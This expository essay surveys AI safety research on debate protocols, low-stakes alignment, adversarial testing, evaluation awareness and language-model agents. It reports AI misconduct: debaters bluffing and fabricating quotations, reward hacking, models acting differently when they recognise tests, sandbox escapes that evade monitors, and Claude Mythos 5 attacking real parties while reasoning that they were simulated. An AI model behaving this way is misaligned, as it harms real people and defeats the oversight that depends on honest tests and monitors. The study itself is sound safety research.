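Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

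A judge who works alone in polynomial time can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. If one AI proposes an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check but perhaps hard to find. A reply from a second AI extends the range again, and so does each further turn.

The theorem is that, with polynomially many turns and optimal play, a suitable polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. It is a standard result that every question in PSPACE can be written in the form "there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … the judge accepts". Alice picks x₀, x₂ and so on to make the judge accept, and Bob picks x₁, x₃ and so on to make the judge reject. Alice can force a win if the statement is true, and Bob can if it is false, so under optimal play the winner is the one who is right.

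The theorem assumes that the judge applies a fixed rule without error, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that both play perfectly. It doesn't show that training will find that perfect play. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people judge well enough. They worry in particular that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

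The judge's time is less of a problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the debate a judge has to inspect and concludes that very few human judgments can be enough even for complex tasks.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter most. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and for a large range he can find out only by counting an enormous amount himself.

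*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and decide later what it had meant. The remedy was to save a copy of the debater at the moment of each statement, so that the opponent could ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt its answer to what came later. With computationally unlimited debaters, this change also extends the theorem to a larger class than PSPACE.

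One tactic they couldn't stop was the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many steps. Only a few of the steps are wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Both know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't point to the error.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but neither debater can find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, because it has none below some point X and none above it. One of these statements is false, but a debater who could identify the false one in every round could factor the number. If the debate follows branches at random, it will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

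Even if the judge learns to distrust this argument, Barnes and Christiano could construct less obvious ones for every physics question they were studying. In their method, the debater picks a substantial claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. Before long, the debater has either arrived at a true claim or collected enough plausible falsehoods to make the wrong answer easy to defend.

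The judge can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments often take this form too. In some of these honest arguments, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure of individual steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish only what they could have written out as a checkable proof. They expected the problem to affect amplification too.

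### Writing out every step

One response is to work within this limit. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the human judges only that step. Bob can check each step as it stands, so he doesn't have to search for a hidden error.

The paper's example is a contract written by an AI, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer would need a long time to read the whole contract but can quickly rule on the one sentence the debaters dispute. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the argument is, and the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. A version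 of the result also covers human judgments that vary randomly.

The drawback is that the AI has to write out its full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach a conclusion through a short calculation, but the argument for it would be impossibly long if every step had to make sense to a person. An AI that writes code, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works before anyone had asked about it. Recursive debate was supposed to avoid this by expanding only the part in dispute.

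### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to recursion but changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to his error, positive if she has the direction right and negative if she doesn't. Bob's estimates must be consistent from one round to the next, and in the last round the human judge supplies the truth.

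Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which have to be true, and that exactly one is false but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that he is too low on one of them, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help Alice if she can't find it either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, can always find estimates whose errors she can't exploit on average. The multiple is small only if Alice uses few subclaims. In the proof, it contains a factor of 2³ʸ for y subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

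But an honest Alice may now lose. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and Bob again gives each a 90% chance, while insisting that one must be false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.1 off on each subclaim, so Alice earns little by exposing him. After three such splits, his error on any one subclaim could be as small as 0.001.

To rule this out, the protocol requires a stable argument. Change the answers to the subclaims at random, in any pattern, so that each one changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

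P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

For a conclusion that needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q, which doesn't help. But suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. If Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, he must be off by at least 0.25 on some study. Rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that Alice's eventual gain outweighs her earlier losses.

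An honest Alice therefore wins if she can find a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim in it. A dishonest Alice loses on average even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument, which makes the system less useful but doesn't produce false answers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the current version corrects the error.

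Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice answers each subclaim herself. If her argument is more sensitive to errors than the agreed ρ, Bob can show this and win at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

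In their example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some claim. If most papers in the field actually don't, at least a quarter of the papers on her list must be false entries, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one when he picks a paper from the list at random. If she had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false entry could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50.

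A false claim that goes through d rounds gets caught with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching it. Checking every branch, with 99 papers at each level, would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Unlike the 2025 result, this guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

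Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so the need for stability is not specific to one design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the claims that lack stable arguments are mostly mathematical, in which case a computer could check formal proofs of them. But many questions about safety also require every part of the answer to be right. For example, a program is secure only if no part of it has a hole that an attacker can use. If the program has several independent layers of defence, someone might be able to use them to make a stable argument that it is secure.

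### Can the judges judge?

All of these protocols assume that the judge's final decisions are reliable. Irving and colleagues began with a toy version in which a small image classifier, acting as judge, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one wrong digit in advance.

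Later researchers instead hid a text from the judge, letting only the debaters read the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In a 2023 study, debate led to better judgments than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. A 2024 study found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker ones judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But another 2024 study found that when judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer alone. Hiding a text gives the debaters an advantage in knowledge. This is easier to arrange than an advantage in reasoning, but it is a weaker test of a method meant for AIs that reason better than people.

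Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total and hid no information from them. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy did not rise (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

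This is a real improvement, but guessing would score 50%, so a single judge's verdict after a debate was still a poor guide to the truth. AI judges started much higher and improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop may be due to chance.

Debaters can also exploit the judge's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater in each pair used arguments that play on a bias, and 119 of 188 judges sided with that debater. Only two of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies chose that debater, which is encouraging, but eight judges are far too few to rely on. Noticing a bias didn't seem to help, since eight of the 13 judges who mentioned one still chose the debater who used it.

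*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence for the claim that lying is harder. The advantage it reports goes to sincere debaters, who can still be wrong.

### Training the debaters

Most of these studies used models that had not been trained to debate, whereas the reduction is about what training produces. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the more direct test at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Alice solved a problem and Bob criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times, and Alice's reward was her share of the votes, while Bob's was the rest. The training never used the correct answers, so the experimenters could use them to measure whether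 Alice was getting better at mathematics or just at persuading the judge.

In the comparison without Bob, Alice learned to persuade. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, she developed none of these tricks, and her accuracy didn't fall.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
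|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% |
| judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| reward for correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and debate's stability matters more. When nobody has the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue past that point.

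Bob behaved less well. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, and they think debate training leads debaters to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did. When the experimenters weakened the judge, Bob made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply partly compensated for the weaker judge.

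Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would end up telling the truth. Here only Alice's answers became more reliable, and since one model played both parts, the same network learned both to solve problems and to bluff. A user would have to make sure that the model was answering as Alice. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

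*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate on code and logic problems, without any training, and identifies two conditions for it to succeed. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's statements instead of just summarising them. In two pairings of models that didn't meet these conditions, debate had no effect, and judges did much less checking of their own once a critic was involved. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

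That is convenient for developers, but it means these experiments barely test the theory. The theorems depend on many rounds that narrow a dispute, and obfuscated arguments are a problem in long arguments. A method that works with one critique of a mathematics solution may still fail on a question that needs twenty levels of subclaims.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them then at the UK AI Security Institute, work out what a safety case based on debate would have to contain.

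The example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours at a time, then delivers a paper. The company resets the data centre after each run. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates several times whether the paper is sound, and the paper has to pass every time.

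The case makes four claims. Training has made the AI good at the debate game. An AI that is good at the game gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. That fraction stays small while the AI is in use. And so few errors can't cause a disaster in this setting. Debate theory mainly supports the second claim, so the case needs a good deal more:

- *Debaters that explore well in training.* An AI might avoid trying some winning argument so that training never reinforces it. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule it out. One idea is to train Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's score hardly drops, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back in training.
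- *Judges without systematic errors.* Random mistakes average out over training, but a bias that all judges share does not. In practice a model would stand in for most human judgments, so it would also have to imitate the judges faithfully.
- *Stable arguments for most of the questions.* Otherwise the system is safe but seldom answers.
- *Training that continues during use.* An AI that behaved well in training might stop when its work changes, or when it no longer expects to be trained.
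- *A setting that tolerates some errors.* If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and a run of 1,000 actions contains ten errors, the company is safe. But an average error rate of 1% does not by itself prevent the errors from all falling in the same run.

Correct answers are also not enough for good research. A paper can mislead without containing a false statement, and a researcher's sense of which experiment to try next may be sound but impossible to defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Li and colleagues have since strengthened the theory behind the second claim, and Kenton and colleagues have shown that debate training can work on a hard task, but neither result deals with exploration hacking.

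Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for mostly writing theirs to justify a finished system at release. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, which starts from the training method and continues into use, but the sketch covers few hazards. It works through research sabotage in detail and leaves malicious code and escape from the data centre to similar arguments that it does not write out.

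## From good average behaviour to safety in every decision

The safety case for debate works only if a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster. Most of the other constructions need the same condition, because they guarantee only good behaviour on average. Christiano's theorem about the question-answerer compares average accuracy over a run, and a single terrible decision can dominate a reinforcement learner's total regret. Bengio's safety bound directly limits the probability of serious harm, but it doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

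In 2021 Christiano based a research strategy on this limitation. He divided alignment roughly into the case where only average behaviour matters and the problem of preventing catastrophes, and proposed solving the average case first.

### When no single decision matters much

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. In such a situation, they care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. An AI that could quickly corrupt its own training, or seize resources from people, would violate this condition.

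He argues that in a low-stakes situation developers mainly need a good objective, meaning a way of scoring decisions that rewards what people want. They don't have to foresee every tricky case. The system may handle a new kind of case badly at first, but its mistakes do little harm in the time it takes developers to score those decisions and retrain it.

To state this precisely, let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the most that any one output can change this utility. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from a given decision. The goal over T decisions is to fall short of an aligned system by no more than about

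ρ × k × √T,

up to a constant factor.

We replace an aligned system's decisions with the real system's one at a time, as in the theorem about the question-answerer. If the aligned system would output y*ₜ and the real one outputs yₜ, the loss at step t is Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). The shortfall is the sum of these losses. If developers can score outputs by U, the shortfall is therefore an ordinary regret, which learning theory can bound. With suitable scores, gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, has a regret that grows only as fast as √T.

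Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, each of which can lose at most 1 unit, and learns from each before making the next. Its total shortfall is then on the order of 1,000 units, or 0.001 per decision. If a single decision can lose up to 1,000,000 units, the same formula gives a total shortfall of a billion units, enough to allow a thousand of the worst possible mistakes. By this formula, the system would have to make 10¹⁸ decisions to bring the average shortfall back down to 0.001, and a fatal early mistake could prevent it from making that many.

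The √T bound also requires the loss to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no false low points where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and Christiano has no proof for them. He expects a similar result because getting stuck in training would hold back unaligned systems too. For a method to be acceptable, researchers also have to show that training can find an aligned system about as easily as an unaligned one.

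Nobody can compute U exactly either, since the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Christiano would settle for a system that people expect to do as well as an aligned one, given what they know at the time.

The low-stakes problem is still hard. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still ruin that world gradually if nobody understood the steps. One reader of his proposal pointed out that with retraining, the system doesn't have to generalise far, but only because the scores have to instead. Developers still have no reliable way to score decisions that people can't evaluate, so another reader's later judgement that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem seems too generous.

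### Whether the AI sets the stakes

A reader who summarised the proposal liked it because it assumes low stakes, which are a feature of the environment developers are given rather than of the AI they have to build. Assuming that the AI is trying to maximise the true reward, for example, would be less fair. Christiano doubted that this second assumption even has a clear meaning when several versions of the reward fit the training data.

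He agreed with the reader's point and added that the assumption doesn't excuse designers from dealing with high stakes that their own algorithms introduce. But he conceded that the separation isn't perfect, because U depends partly on how developers train the system.

A capable system can raise the stakes in at least two ways, one of which is speed. No system can lose more than ρ × T in total, so the bound is informative only if k is smaller than √T. If a system makes a million decisions a day and its developers retrain it every night, k is about a million. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is then uninformative until the system has made a trillion decisions, which would take about 2,700 years.

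The other is skill. Strictly, ρ covers every output the system could give, including those it isn't skilled enough to find. A text channel that could carry working attack code is therefore high-stakes even if the chatbot using it is poor and will almost never produce such code. A more skilled model might produce it, so developers who judge the stakes by what earlier models did will underestimate them.

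People can also be wrong about the environment. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately enabled internet access in its July 2026 test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

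### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Learning by trial and error fails when one trial can be fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. They therefore let the agent ask a mentor.

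Being able to ask for help doesn't by itself make an agent safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make catastrophe nearly certain.

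They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn under ordinary conditions, and that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, but before each action it checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a similar enough situation. If so, it takes the action, and if not, it asks the mentor.

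The 2025 paper turns this into a general reduction, with the bound

added risk ≤ L × ε × R.

Here R bounds how often the ordinary algorithm would disagree with the mentor, ε is the greatest distance at which a situation still counts as familiar, and L is how quickly the risk of borrowed advice grows with distance. If R is 50, ε is 0.01 and L is 0.1, the agent's total risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by at most 5 percentage points. With a suitable ε, the added risk approaches zero as the number of decisions grows. Plaut and colleagues also prove that an agent that avoids catastrophe in this sense earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

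This is a true reduction from a high-stakes problem to a low-stakes one, but the agent may need to ask for help very often. If n numbers describe a situation, the guarantee allows for about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) requests for help in T decisions. With n = 10, that is around 530,000 requests in a million decisions. At this rate, the share of decisions that need help would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ decisions. The agent also needs a perfect way of measuring how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem.

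### Rehearsing emergencies

Developers can instead simulate the emergency in training. If an agent gives away the passwords of a simulated company, nobody loses anything, so developers can score the decision and train on it like any other. In adversarial training, people or other AIs search for situations where the system would do harm, and developers train it to behave better in them. Christiano thought a good objective would help here too, since the searchers need a way to recognise harm.

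Suppose an agent gets through 10,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. The testers can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.03% of such cases. If it later meets 1,000 real emergencies, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean a 26% chance of at least one disaster. To reduce that chance to 1%, the testers would need about 300,000 simulated emergencies without a failure. That may be feasible, because simulations can run many times faster than real emergencies.

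This calculation assumes that the simulated emergencies are a fair sample of real ones, and that the agent behaves the same way in both. Searching for harmful situations helps with the first assumption, because it can make the sample harder than real life. But it can't find a failure that depends on something the testers can't imitate. For example, an agent that would misbehave only after a real change of government, and could tell when one was simulated, would pass every test.

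### Models that recognise tests

Language models are getting better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were tests. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

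These figures measure what models can do when asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in the activations of all six models it studied. Many models now raise the question of whether they are being tested without being prompted. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

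An agent that rarely misbehaves in tests could then misbehave much more often in use. Suppose an agent recognises 95% of simulated emergencies as simulations but also mistakes 5% of real emergencies for simulations, and that it does harm in 10% of the emergencies it believes are real and in none of the others. It will do harm in 0.5% of simulated emergencies and 9.5% of real ones, which is 19 times as often. Running more tests would make the estimate of 0.5% more precise but would not reveal the higher rate in use.

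Training on the failures may not help either, because the agent could get a perfect score by learning to recognise the remaining 5% of tests instead of learning to behave well everywhere. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) has the same problem, since an honest reporter and a human simulator both pass the training.

However, the 96% figure matters less than the difference between how often the model suspects a test during testing and in real use, because a model that suspected a test equally often in both would behave the same in both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures part of this difference by comparing how often the model says, in safety tests and in real traffic, that it is being tested. The rates were similar except in one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). But, as the report notes, a model may recognise a test without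 mentioning it.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can also recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. It also cites a study that found recognising a test and acting on the recognition to be separate abilities.

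The newest models may be different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

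*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses larger figures from Anthropic. The company examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the other test results for the effect of this awareness.

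A model may also behave worse when it thinks nothing is real, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July 2026 incident in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

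This is also an argument against rehearsing emergencies. An agent that has practised on thousands of fake disasters has good reason to assume that the next one is fake too. That assumption is harmless if the agent has learned to behave well whether or not it thinks a disaster is real, but it is hard to test whether it has.

Newer Claude models behaved better in the replays, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or better recognition of tests. Researchers could try to settle such disputes by changing a model's activations. In an experiment cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues adjusted a model's activations so that it acted during tests as it did with real users. However, they had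 trained the model to act differently when it recognised a test, so they already knew what behaviour to look for.

### Lowering the stakes in use

Developers who can't trust tests can still try to make deployment less dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends relying less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, with live monitoring and repeated authorisation. In terms of Christiano's bound, a monitor that blocks harmful actions lowers ρ, and a gradual release gives developers time to learn from mistakes while the system is still making few decisions.

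But more capable models can also evade monitors more often. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, a monitor checked the models' actions but couldn't read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A monitor may therefore be most useful against harm that takes many steps, while preventing a single quick action, such as sending the passwords, still depends on the agent's own behaviour.

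## Language-model agents, which combine several capabilities

Companies build most of today's agents from language models, and a language-model agent combines several capabilities that the reductions treat separately. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms knows what information a booking form requires because it learned to predict text. It keeps trying until it has booked a room because later training rewarded it for finishing tasks. It may write pages of reasoning before choosing an action, and a program around the model carries out each click and reports the result.

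Each part can go wrong in its own way:

| Part of the agent | What developers score | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a predictor, from pretraining on text | its forecast of the next token | it continues a text as a harmful author would |
| a reinforcement learner, from later training | answers and finished tasks | it games the scores |
| reasoning at run time | mainly the result it leads to | it finds a plan that nobody anticipated |
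| the surrounding software | nothing, since programmers write it | it turns a bad answer into a bad action |

A single network does the predicting, the reward-seeking and the reasoning, so developers can't replace one of these without changing the others. Settings that people choose after training also affect the agent. UK AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. On long tasks, the agent's software also has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, so the agent's understanding of its situation depends partly on what it wrote earlier.

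### Solving A, then B, then A+B

Christiano hoped to find a recipe for building an aligned analog of each kind of powerful AI that research might produce, with the extra work growing more slowly than the research effort. In an online discussion, he said he would get technique A working, then technique B, then the two together, giving priority to the combinations he expected people to use. He thought that in many cases anyone who could handle A and B could also handle A+B, though some interactions would certainly cause new problems.

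A critic objected that recipes for aligning two capabilities may not yield a recipe for aligning their combination. Someone with the intermediate products of both lines of research might build a more efficient unaligned system, and there might be no aligned system to match it. There could also be a recipe for aligning the combination but none for the parts. The critic therefore thought that any meaningful claim would have to treat all AI research as a single programme.

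For example, suppose a translation system has one component that predicts how people would rate a translation and another that searches for the text with the highest predicted rating. The predictor may be accurate, and the search may work as intended. But suppose one candidate in a million would get the highest rating because it manipulates the reader. A program that writes a single translation will almost never produce such a text, while one that compares ten million candidates will find about ten. Christiano conceded that systems of this kind could well make his most ambitious goal impossible.

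It is also unclear where one technique ends and another begins. A good reinforcement learner can learn to write and run a search program, or to train another model. Christiano answered that he only had to match the learning algorithm, and that anything the agent later decides to build is a separate problem. His test was whether a trustworthy human in the AI's place would face the same difficulty. This division is reasonable, but it leaves out a lot when agents routinely write and run programs.

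Combining capabilities also makes some premises of the earlier constructions less likely to hold. Hubinger and colleagues' precautions for predictors assume that the model still forecasts text, but training on reward may change that. Bengio's safety argument assumes no training on the consequences of answers, so it doesn't cover a predictor trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Hugh's harmless opportunities to cheat work only on a learner that takes any reward on offer, and a model that learned from human writing might decline to cheat, as some people would.

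However, pretraining has eased Christiano's worry that a reinforcement learner might gain influence before it understood people. This is a mild case of the critic's second possibility, that the combination is easier to align than one of its parts.

### Why planning is the likely sticking point

Christiano was at first hopeful about AlphaGo Zero's combination of a learned network and search. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he wrote that a solution to alignment could be used directly in this design, and that this might get us much of the way to an aligned AI if powerful AI happened to look like AlphaGo Zero.

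Go has rules that determine who won, however, and most tasks don't. In 2018 Christiano described a benchmark that applies the same design to the real world. Developers train three components together:

- A *world model* predicts what the AI will observe after each action.
- A *reward function* predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and observations.
- A *policy and value function* suggest promising actions and estimate how well things will go from there. They guide a tree search and learn from what it finds, as AlphaGo's network does.

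The imaginary AI that guards the diamond in its vault works in much the same way.

The guide greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible plans works. Trying them one by one takes about half a million attempts on average. A guide that picks the right option with probability 0.9 at each choice has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of finding the plan on each attempt, so it needs about eight attempts on average.

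One problem with the benchmark is the scoring. Christiano thinks it would not work for people to score a plan either by whether it leaves them in control or by whether its outcome is good. They can tell whether they seem to be in control but not whether they are, so a planner gains by taking control while making it look as if they still have it. To judge the outcome directly, they would have to evaluate a whole future world from what appears on a screen.

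The network that guides the search may also favour the wrong outcomes, because many networks would do equally well in training while favouring somewhat different ones. If it does, the search will pursue those outcomes very effectively.

Model-free reinforcement learning has both problems too, but planning makes them worse. A learner that doesn't plan has to try a behaviour to learn that it scores well, which gives people some chance to notice. A planner can consider millions of sequences that nobody has tried and select the one with the highest predicted score, which may be high only because of an error in the reward function. Developers can correct such errors by having people score the bad cases. Christiano thinks developers would be in serious trouble only if the reward function were very hard to fix, because each correction would then push the planner towards cases that require more influence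 over the world to reach.

Christiano's own scheme, the cycle of overseers, covers only systems that work by learning. Jessica Taylor notes in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* that this leaves out kinds of thinking that are hard to learn, such as search and logic. Christiano replied elsewhere that he saw a straightforward way to add search, but it depended on parts of the scheme that he had not yet got working.

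Critics doubted that this would be efficient. Suppose an agent that searches for a string of digits passing some test has learned a shortcut: the first digit nearly always depends on whether the input is even. A new overseer has to find a longer string and splits the problem between copies of the agent. The overseer can't see the shortcut inside the copies, so each copy may search half of the possibilities in vain. One suggested remedy is to ask a copy how likely each half is to contain the answer before searching either. This recovers some shortcuts, but probably not those that take a different form. Christiano thought the harder question was how to search at all without introducing harmful optimization.

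Language models do much of their planning in written reasoning, without a separate tree search. This is an advantage because people can read the reasoning. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident at all without the model's reasoning.

But a model can also use written reasoning to make excuses. Mythos 5 often concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Human programmers who use AI assistants keep such files too, so the file was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training to complete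 tasks causes it, but their evidence for that is indirect. Such reasoning may make a monitor that reads it less likely to flag the model's behaviour. After a similar incident at Anthropic, the company judged that its own monitor would probably not have flagged what the model did.
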